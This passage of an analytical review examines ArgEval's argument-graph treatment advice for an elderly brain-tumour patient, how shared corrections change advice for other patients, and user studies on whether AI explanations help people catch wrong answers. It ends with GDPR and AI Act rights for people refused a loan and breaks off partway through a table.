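For each new patient, the model fills in the shared list from the case description. A program then removes every argument whose condition fails, along with any arguments attached below it, and DF-QuAD scores what remains. The model writes and scores the arguments without access to the patient's case, so it cannot slant them towards an answer it has already reached for that patient.

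### One patient and one operation

The paper follows an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which rates how well a patient manages daily life, is 90 out of 100. The model records that the tumour involves critical structures and that a surgeon could not remove it safely. This is the graph for surgery:

| Argument | Role | Base score | Condition | Applies to him? |
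|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole tumour improves survival | supports | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky 70 to 100 | no |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | supports | 0.8 | grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | no |
| If the location makes removal unsafe, doctors should take a biopsy instead | attacks | 0.88 | critical structures involved, or Karnofsky 49 or lower | yes |
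| Trials in elderly patients have not shown that surgery extends life more than a biopsy | attacks | 0.7 | grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | yes |

The claim that doctors should consider surgery starts at 0.5. Both supporting arguments no longer count. The attacking arguments have a combined force of 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, which lowers the claim to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.018. ArgEval therefore advises against surgery.

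As with ArgLLMs, the explanation is intrinsic, but the base scores come from a language model. The patient's properties also come from the model, but a doctor can check those against the patient's notes. Checking an argument against the guidelines takes more work, because ArgEval links each treatment to all the passages that mention it but does not link each argument to the passage it is based on.

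### The test on 360 constructed patients

The researchers combined four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three results for a genetic marker and two sexes to make 360 patients. A language model turned each combination into a short description. The researchers included sex, which should make no difference to treatment, as a distraction, but they do not report whether it affected any recommendation.

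For each patient in the test, nine treatments are labelled "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", giving 3,240 labels in total. An algorithm assigned the labels using rules that an oncologist helped to shape and then reviewed. The test therefore measures agreement with one set of rules, not how patients fared.

Label match is the share of scores that fit their labels. A score from 0.5 to 1 fits "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 fits "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 fits "not recommended". The ranges overlap to allow for medical uncertainty. But if the endpoints count, a score of exactly 0.5 fits all three labels, so a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would have a perfect label match without helping doctors choose between treatments. A second measure, ranking quality, helps to address this problem by comparing the order of the treatments with the ideal order. It gives the top places the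 most weight and equals 1 when the order is perfect.

The researchers compared ArgEval with two other methods, using two small open-weight models. In the first, the model reads the guideline passages and the patient's description and scores each treatment directly. The second is a version of ArgLLMs that writes a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table shows the versions with the best label match, and the worst for ArgEval. Tokens are the words and word fragments that the model generates:

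| Model | Method | Label match | Ranking quality | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Direct question | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 6.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgLLMs, best of 4 | 0.8676 | 0.9629 | 19.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, best of 8 | 0.8485 | 0.9422 | 1.93 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ArgEval, worst of 8 | 0.4432 | 0.9293 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B | Direct question | 0.8630 | 0.9527 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgLLMs, best of 4 | 0.8617 | 0.9735 | 21.73 |
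| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, best of 8 | 0.8818 | 0.9771 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | ArgEval, worst of 8 | 0.6284 | 0.8957 | 1.36 |

ArgEval with Qwen3-30B has the best label match in the whole test. With gpt-oss-20b, asking the model directly gives a better match than any of the eight versions of ArgEval. The comparison also slightly favours ArgEval, because it uses the best of eight ArgEval attempts but only one attempt at the direct question.

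The reduction in generated tokens is clearer. The highest count for any version of ArgEval was less than half the lowest for direct questioning and about a ninth of the lowest for ArgLLMs. Once the graphs exist, the model only has to process each patient's description, so the reduction per patient should grow with the number of patients.

The main weakness is the wide spread in performance between versions. One clear cause is that some versions let the model score the treatment itself before considering any arguments. Each of these did worse than the matching version that started the treatment at 0.5, by 15 percentage points on average. Dejl and colleagues suggest that the model gives a generally good treatment a high starting score even when that treatment is wrong for the patient.

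The other settings had no consistent effect. With one layer of arguments and a starting score of 0.5, the expert's three questions raised gpt-oss-20b's label match from 0.69 to 0.80. With two layers they lowered it from 0.85 to 0.70. For Qwen3-30B, the questions lowered the match with one layer and raised it with two. The models generate text partly at random and the paper gives one result per version, so chance may explain much of this. A hospital that built its graphs only once could get a poor set by chance, and any flaw in them would affect every patient.

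### What the researchers corrected

For their study of corrections, Dejl and colleagues chose a version with moderate results, a label match of 0.8009. It had made two mistakes about the 85-year-old man. The calculation above shows his graph for surgery after they had fixed one of them. These are the four highest-ranked treatments on his original list, where Gy (gray) is the unit of radiation dose:

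| Treatment | Label | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy, 40 Gy in 15 sessions | recommended | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Radiotherapy, 60 Gy in 30 sessions | not recommended | 0.51 | just under 0.5 |
| Surgery | not recommended | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Temozolomide (chemotherapy) | recommended | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The other five treatments scored below 0.5 and did not change.

The graph had suitable conditions for surgery, but the model did not infer from "thalamus" in the case that they applied. The researchers clarified two descriptions in the shared list to specify that a tumour cannot be removed safely if it has spread into deep structures such as the thalamus, and that the critical structures include the thalamus and the brainstem. The model then recorded the man's properties correctly.

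The problem with the longer course of radiotherapy lay in the scores. Four arguments supported it on the ground that it suits patients in good general condition, and two attacked it on the ground that the shorter course is usually better for elderly patients. The researchers lowered the supporters from 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.87 to 0.75 each, and raised the attackers from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90:

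| | Supporting force | Attacking force | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9999 | 0.9700 | 0.5150 |
| After | 0.9961 | 0.9970 | 0.4995 |

Six changes moved the score by less than 0.02 because of how DF-QuAD merges arguments. Several strong arguments on one side have a combined force close to 1, whatever their exact scores. When both sides have strong arguments, the two forces nearly cancel and the score stays near 0.5. A doctor would have to completely refute at least three of the four original supporting arguments to bring the treatment's score to 0.5 or below.

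The researchers also seem to have chosen the new scores to get the result they wanted, much as in the search for link weights that reverse a neural network's decision. They gave all four supporters the same score, with no separate reason for each. A doctor who thought these arguments left out age could instead add an age limit to their conditions. A limit of 70 would remove all four for this man, and even with the original attackers the score would drop to 0.015. His doctor could then see much more clearly that the treatment is unsuitable, and the graph would show why.

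The man's label match rose from seven out of nine to nine out of nine, and his ranking quality rose from 0.877 to 1. For ranking quality, a recommended treatment in place *k* scores 1 / log₂(*k* + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total. Before the correction, his two recommended treatments were first and fourth, so they scored 1 + 0.431 out of a possible 1 + 0.631. Afterwards they were first and second, but temozolomide's lead over the longer radiotherapy course was too small to show at two decimal places.

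### Why the advice for other patients changed

Across all 360 patients, label match rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a net gain of about 251 correct labels, only two of which were for the man. Ranking quality rose from 0.9654 to 0.9775.

The rest changed because all the patients share the same graphs and descriptions. The tumour is in the thalamus or the brainstem in 240 of the 360 cases, so a clearer description of those locations could correct the advice on surgery for many of them. The new scores for the radiotherapy arguments apply to every patient who meets the conditions of those arguments. Patients with the same surviving arguments get the same score, so they cross the 0.5 threshold together.

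Conditions also limit the correction's effect on patients who did not need it. If a fit 50-year-old meets the conditions of all four supporting arguments and neither of the attacking arguments, her score for the longer course falls only from almost 1 to 0.998.

A doctor using ArgEval can therefore choose between local and global contestation by choosing what to change:

| Change | Patients affected |
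|---|---|
| Correct "safe removal possible" in this man's record | only him |
| Reword the description of "safe removal possible" | anyone whose record changes as a result, for every treatment with a condition that uses it |
| Change a base score in one treatment's graph | everyone who meets that argument's condition |
| Remove a treatment from the list | everyone |

In the example from Vasileiou and colleagues, a physician adds an argument that a drug is contraindicated, which changes only one recommendation. In ArgEval, she could add the same argument to the general graph with a condition attached, and it would apply to every later patient with that contraindication.

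Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if challenging its reasoning in one case can improve its results in others. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but gives little idea of how often it would happen in a hospital, because the researchers made the corrections themselves, knew the right answers and chose a version with room to improve. They left tests with users to future work. The corrected patient is also in the test set, but his two labels hardly affect the results. A bigger limitation is that the test patients differ from one another in only five properties, far fewer than real patients do.

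The corrected version had the best results of any method using gpt-oss-20b, but it matched only about three more labels out of 3,240 than asking the model directly. Some of its gain may also come from scores that moved from just above 0.5 to just below it, a change that corrects the label but that a doctor would barely notice. The paper does not show how much each of the two corrections contributed, or how many labels went from right to wrong.

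### Learning an exception from one complaint

ArgEval's users decide how widely a correction should apply. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025), a program that learns rules from past decisions decides this instead. It writes the rules in assumption-based argumentation, the framework behind the dispute trees for the hotel.

In their example, a bank has given Claudia a loan and refused Bob. Both have jobs, but Bob has been on leave. The program learns that people with jobs get a loan unless they have had a career break, and that leave counts as a break. Jo, who has a job and has been on maternity leave, challenges her refusal. The program responds in three steps:

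1. It adds an assumption to the rule that leave counts as a break, so the rule can now have exceptions.
2. It records Jo as an exception.
3. It replaces her name with a fact about her, which is that she took maternity leave.

Every later applicant who has a job and has been on maternity leave now gets a loan, while Bob's refusal stands. Jo does not have to give a reason. She disputes only the output, the simplest of the three targets that Leofante and colleagues distinguish, and the program finds a reason for her. The reason is sensible here because maternity leave is the only recorded fact that separates her from Bob. With fuller records, the program might base the exception on an irrelevant difference, such as her postcode.

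Unlike ArgEval, the program requires any revision to still give the right answer for every earlier example. De Angelis and colleagues prove that such a revision exists whenever the program could have learned suitable rules from scratch with the new case included. The guarantee is weaker if the rules allow several acceptable sets of arguments, because only one of those sets has to get all the examples right.

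The safeguard also protects old mistakes. Bob cannot challenge his own refusal, because the program learned from it and treats it as correct. A regulator who thinks the bank's past refusals were biased cannot challenge them either, for the same reason. De Angelis and colleagues leave such conflicts to later work, along with challenges to rules and challenges based on new facts.

The researchers tested the program on six public data sets. It first learned from 90% of the cases and then took in ten more, one at a time. Revising the rules was always faster than starting again. On data about mushrooms, starting again took about eight to ten minutes, while revising took less than 12 seconds and produced almost the same number of rules. But the new cases were chosen at random from the data, not taken from complaints, and the researchers did not measure whether the revised rules judged unseen cases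 more accurately.

### Who may change the shared reasoning

ArgEval applies a bad correction as widely as a good one. Suppose a hospital manager wants to free up radiotherapy machines. The longer course takes 30 sessions and the shorter one 15, so he adds an argument against the longer course, with a score of 1 and no condition. The longer course's score then falls from almost 1 to just under 0.5 for the fit 50-year-old and every patient like her. The explanation is still faithful and includes the manager's argument, but that helps only if a doctor reads the argument, doubts it and can get it removed.

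Honest mistakes can spread in the same way, as they already do in hospital software that uses ordinary rules. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases of false or missing alerts. A common cause was a shared list of ways to give a drug that wrongly included routes that do not carry it through the whole body. Such errors are probably not rare. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites a 2016 analysis by Wright and others, who found signs that faults in these systems are widespread and that existing checks fail to catch them before they reach users.

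Dejl and colleagues explain what users can change in ArgEval but not which users should be allowed to make changes or who should review them. In the hospital system described in *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists propose each rule, and the wider pharmacy team and a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists must then approve it. A similar committee would probably have stopped the manager. It would also slow good corrections, so it makes sense to let doctors correct their own patients' records immediately and reserve review for changes to the shared graphs and descriptions.

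Reviewers would need to see which patients' advice a change would alter. ArgEval makes this easy when the change is to a base score, because a program can rescore all the stored patients without using the language model. If a description were reworded, the model would have to read the cases again. Reviewers should see the individual recommendations that get worse as well as the average, since the average can improve even when a small group is harmed.

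The researchers tested against known answers, which is harder to do outside an experiment. They took those answers from a short set of rules that covers every test case, and a hospital with such rules would have little need for ArgEval. Without such rules, experts would have to agree on the right advice for a sample of patients and keep that sample up to date.

Waiting for complaints would not be enough, because people notice some errors more easily than others. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that missing alerts can go unnoticed for long periods. A doctor who sees ArgEval recommend surgery on the thalamus will probably object, but she may not notice that a suitable treatment has fallen to 0.49.

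Corrections can also go out of date. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in clinical recommendations among the causes of faulty alerts. When a guideline changes, a hospital could run ArgEval on the new version to build new graphs, but the model would then generate new arguments and scores. The ArgEval paper offers no way to carry over earlier corrections, so someone would have to record each correction and the reason for it, then decide whether it still applies.

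## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A doctor can correct ArgEval only if she notices that its advice is wrong. Human oversight of any AI system likewise depends on people accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. An explanation that makes people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones raises trust without improving oversight.

If an AI system is right half the time, and people accept 60% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, they judge 55% of its answers correctly. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, they still judge 55% correctly. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the same increase would raise the share they judge correctly from 58% to 67%, even though they have become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experiments therefore have to report how often people accept right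 answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The right-of-way game could not provide both rates because its software never made mistakes, and the experiments with Dutch citizens measured trust and willingness to follow police advice instead.

### Five ways to present a language model's answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems from an Indian entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which they could follow but probably not solve. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

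The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, and the other's argued both for and against it.

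| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw reasons on both sides, and the most when they saw only reasons in favour. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as wide with reasoning traces, and the summaries raised acceptance of right answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Traces made people more accepting and two-sided explanations made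 them more cautious, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

The paper's introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with showing the answer alone. But in the results, false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, and lowest for two-sided arguments, at 40.9%.

The advantage of two-sided arguments is plausible but far from established, because the groups were small and the results sections report no significance tests. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven wrong answers out of 96. The widest difference in that column, between one-sided and two-sided arguments, would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the explanations made no difference. That estimate treats every judgement as independent, which probably makes it too low.

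Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the traces. But V3, which wrote the one-sided explanations, played no part in producing the answers, so these ratings reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the traces unhelpful. They accepted 36% of those answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found the traces helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly.

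### Why explanations can seem to work

An earlier and much larger experiment had also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

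They did this because earlier experiments had mostly used AI systems that were far better than their users. Anything that makes people agree with such a system raises their accuracy, as in the example of the system that is right 80% of the time. In an experiment by Lai and others on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, which was still below the 87% the AI scored by itself.

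On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's answer did not help, and people scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

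Book reviews were a partial exception, since the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these mistakes to rely on the AI less.

They also tried explaining the two likeliest answers, which is close to giving reasons on both sides. One version did this only when the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Doubting an answer doesn't improve accuracy unless the person then finds a better one. For the logic questions, the explanations were short written arguments that a researcher prepared with the help of a test preparation book, so poor machine-written text cannot explain the result on those questions.

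More fluent explanations do not necessarily help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI model's help, and some also received analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

### Better estimates without better predictions

Some explanations do better. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the AI's output. For example, it might say that a house's predicted price would pass a certain threshold if the house had 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as 115 to 135 square metres. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 236 people that compared both kinds with importance scores for each feature and with no explanation.

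Participants first saw a house's features, the AI's price prediction and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the group with intervals came significantly closer than the group with no explanation. The researchers count this as better understanding of the model. But in the next part of the experiment, without the AI's prediction and the explanation, no group was significantly better at estimating the price or at guessing what the AI would predict, which casts doubt on that interpretation.

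The intervals helped people use a prediction they were shown, but the benefit did not carry over to new houses. Part of the benefit may have come from people moving their estimates closer to the AI's, which tended to be better. In the final part, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves, and those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often when they had full information about the house. The reported results do not separate out the houses on which the AI was badly wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

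In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide eight loan requests with different kinds of help, and separated cases where the AI's prediction was right from cases where it was wrong. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy and increased reliance on the AI when it was right, although participants found them harder to understand.

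### Evidence without a recommendation

Except in a few conditions, all these designs start from the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this is the mistake. He imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

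He calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The program highlights the three that are likely, without ranking them. If she selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it shows that the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other two in the same way before making the decision herself.

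The argument for this design is partly psychological. People who see a recommendation tend to fixate on it and look for evidence that confirms it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that presents only evidence for its own answer gives people little help in finding evidence against it.

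Miller acknowledges that the approach has weaknesses, since people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends it for decisions with fairly high stakes that do not come up often.

An argument graph could support evaluative AI with little change. For example, ArgEval could show a doctor its arguments but hide the final scores, so that she weighs the arguments herself.

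Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. The model was wrong about six of them. Its evidence came from a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how common a feature is among houses in one price class and among all the others:

weight = log (probability of the feature in this class / probability of the feature in the other classes)

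If 60% of expensive houses have a good location but only 20% of the others do, a good location has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against a high price.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence with the recommendation hidden. The evaluative group saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. The table shows how often people's answers matched the model's:

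| What participants saw | Matched when the model was right | Matched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence about all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% |

The gap between the columns is 8 points with a recommendation and 22 points with evidence about every price. The evaluative group missed some good advice but avoided far more bad advice. It also estimated the likelihood of each price better, and took about as long as the other groups. Hiding the recommendation and showing only the evidence for it did not help, because people couldn't tell what the evidence was for and mostly relied on their own knowledge of houses.

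The evaluative group still matched more than half of the model's mistakes. Showing people evidence on both sides does not protect them from error when both sides are misleading. For one house, every piece of evidence supported a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the true price was high.

The advantage in accuracy did not appear in a second test. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. A control group worked alone, and three groups received recommendations (plain, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives) from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

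The recommendations did change how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measure this threshold as

*c* = −½ × (*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*))

where *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0. Someone who accepts 60% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a threshold of about 0.51. Someone who accepts 75% and 20% is about equally good at telling them apart, but has a threshold of about 0.08 and makes twice as many false accusations, if the themes are suspects in a police inquiry.

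Plain recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with working alone, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Explanations without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance. Participants who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. That may be too harsh for this task, because the baseline threshold was very cautious, about 1.16, and the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. The finding matters most where one kind of error is much worse than the other, since an evaluation that reports only accuracy would not show the change.

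### Argument maps compared with plain text

Few researchers have shown users argument graphs. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test. Its program uses a language model, GPT-5.4, to map the reasons for an answer as premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion. Coloured lines mark support and objection. Each box contains a few words, and the full text appears when the user points to it. The comparison group read the same content as ordinary text with headings and bullet points, so only the format differed.

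The 204 participants each answered 15 questions. They gave a first answer to each, saw the reasons and then gave a final answer. For five of the questions, the reasons led to a wrong answer. About half the participants had verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues, and the others had visual puzzles about patterns of shapes.

| Effect of the map compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
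|---|---|---|---|
| Following the AI when it was wrong | 14.4 points less | 19.9 points less | no significant change reported |
| Replacing a wrong AI answer with the right one | 12.7 points more | 18.2 points more | 23.3 points less |

On the verbal puzzles, the map helped people catch errors, but only on the hard ones. Similarly, hints in the right-of-way game helped most under the most complicated rules. Here, though, the comparison group had the same information, so the benefit must come from the layout. The map seems to have let people trace the steps and see where one failed. On the visual puzzles, the map did harm, and people also rejected correct answers 18.6 percentage points more often. They had to translate shapes into sentences and back, and many asked for highlights on the pictures instead.

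People were less satisfied with the map on the verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on the visual ones, where it hurt. One participant with verbal puzzles complained, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic." That difficulty is annoying for the user but rather good for oversight. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would choose the wrong format for both kinds of puzzle, and Miller's show of hands for Prudence calls for the same caution.

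In verbal puzzles, the benefit was concentrated among people who say they enjoy hard thinking. When these people had the map, they followed fewer wrong answers across both kinds of puzzle but also rejected more right ones.

The program starts with a question and an answer, and the language model then builds a map to justify that answer. Unlike an argument graph that makes decisions, the map is fitted to a decision already made. In the researchers' check of the maps, the wrong answers were also picked at random, and the model had to argue for them. Errors in these assigned arguments may be easier to spot than errors the model makes on its own.

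### Finding the wrong argument

None of these experiments asked people to identify a faulty argument and correct it. Participants could only accept an answer, reject it or give another. Even the argument maps were read-only, and Wang and colleagues leave editable maps to future work. The claim that argument graphs let people contest decisions therefore rests on proofs and worked examples, with hardly any evidence about what people do with the graphs.

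The closest thing to such evidence is a follow-up by Le and colleagues, in which 95 people explained their decisions in writing. One participant rejected a recommendation because they thought the model had overlooked that the house was very old. The objection was specific and useful, but in the experiment it changed only that participant's answer.

Vasileiou and colleagues describe their proposal as similar in spirit to evaluative AI, and they ask whether such a system saves any time once people have checked its arguments. The word puzzle results give some reason to doubt that it does. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. They were slower than every other group, including people with no AI help, and no more accurate.

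Vasileiou and colleagues also ask whether people and AI together make fewer errors, and justify their decisions better, than either would alone. In the beer review experiment, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they needed only the AI's answer and its confidence to do so. Nobody has shown that arguments add to this benefit.

Wang and colleagues already have suitable material for testing how easily people find and correct mistakes. When they checked 60 maps that argued for wrong answers, they found three recurring faults, sometimes more than one in the same map:

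| Fault | Maps affected | Correction it would need in an argument graph |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong conclusion from valid evidence | 30 | weaken or remove a link |
| False or invented evidence | 26 | lower a base score or attack the argument |
| Missing evidence | 10 | add an argument |

An experiment could plant one such fault in a graph and ask people to find and repair it. It could compare them with people who have the same arguments as text and with people who work alone. Missing evidence would probably be the hardest fault to detect, because every argument shown could be true. The test should also include graphs without faults, since a person who mistakenly changes a sound argument can turn good advice into bad.

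## A refused loan: what the applicant can challenge in law and in logic

A person who finds the faulty argument in a decision still needs someone who is obliged to consider her objection. Loans are a good test case because European law already gives people some rights when a computer turns them down, and researchers have used loans to work out which objections should succeed.

### Parental leave as an attacking argument

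In the example from Leofante and colleagues, the bank refuses an applicant who has a job but took a career break, because it does not count her as continuously employed. On one of the two readings that Leofante and colleagues give of these rules, the bank assumes that someone is not continuously employed unless a rule shows that she is. The refusal then rests on an assumption that other arguments can attack, and the graph has three arguments:

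- *r*: The applicant is not continuously employed, so the bank refuses the loan.
- *e*: She has a job and no career breaks, so she is continuously employed.
- *f*: Her file records a career break.

Here *e* attacks *r*, and *f* attacks *e*. Nothing attacks *f*, so the refusal stands. But her break was parental leave, which gives her a new argument:

- *p*: She has a job and her only break was parental leave, so she is continuously employed.

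*p* attacks *r* directly. The bank cannot answer *p* with *f*, because *p* accepts that the applicant took a break. No other argument attacks *p*, so the refusal fails, and the bank's own rule about continuously employed people now supports the loan.

The applicant's argument *p* relies on the rule that parental leave doesn't interrupt employment, but the bank has no such rule. If the software accepts only the bank's existing rules, she cannot make the argument until someone at the bank adds this one.

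She could also dispute the refusal without knowing the bank's reasons, for example by arguing that she should get the loan because she repaid two earlier ones on time. This argument and *r* lead to opposite decisions, so each attacks the other, and a cautious reading of the graph accepts neither. The bank would need another rule to break the tie. Third, she could dispute the definition of continuous employment itself.

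| What she challenges | What she has to know | What happens in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | that the bank refused her | her argument and the refusal tie |
| The rule's use in her case | that the bank treated her leave as a break in employment | *p* defeats the refusal, if the bank admits the new rule |
| The rule itself | the bank's definition and how it affects other applicants | nothing, unless the designer made the definition rest on an assumption |

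If the file is wrong and she never took a break, she doesn't need a new rule, because *e* defeats the refusal once the bank deletes *f*. Leofante and colleagues treat such cases as trivial because the model stays the same, but this may be the easiest challenge for an applicant to win.

### What European law makes the bank disclose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that a machine makes alone if they affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, Article 22(3) gives the applicant at least the right to have a human step in, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

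Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have made these rights more useful to people seeking credit. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant can therefore turn to the agency, which helps because the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score.

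The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

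The ruling's requirements suggest which argument graphs would satisfy it, although it doesn't mention such graphs. The graph of the refused loan would probably pass if the bank's software really decides in this way, because it shows which facts the bank used (the applicant's job and her break) and how they led to the refusal. A graph that only imitates a neural network would probably fail, however convincing it looked, because it doesn't describe the procedure the bank applied. An exact graph of a large network would be faithful but about as useful to her as the algorithm. A graph whose scores come from a language model is a harder case, since it shows how the scores produced the decision but not how her data produced the scores.

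### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats software that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

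*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education. The postponement also covers credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation did not amend Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113* of the Act.

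It is less clear whether a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit software as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The new regulation also exempts systems that reach the market before that date, and later copies of the same model, unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts them from the whole Act, so a bank could keep using a 2027 credit system for years without owing applicants an explanation under Article 86.

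| Provision | What it provides | Does it cover a loan refused in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
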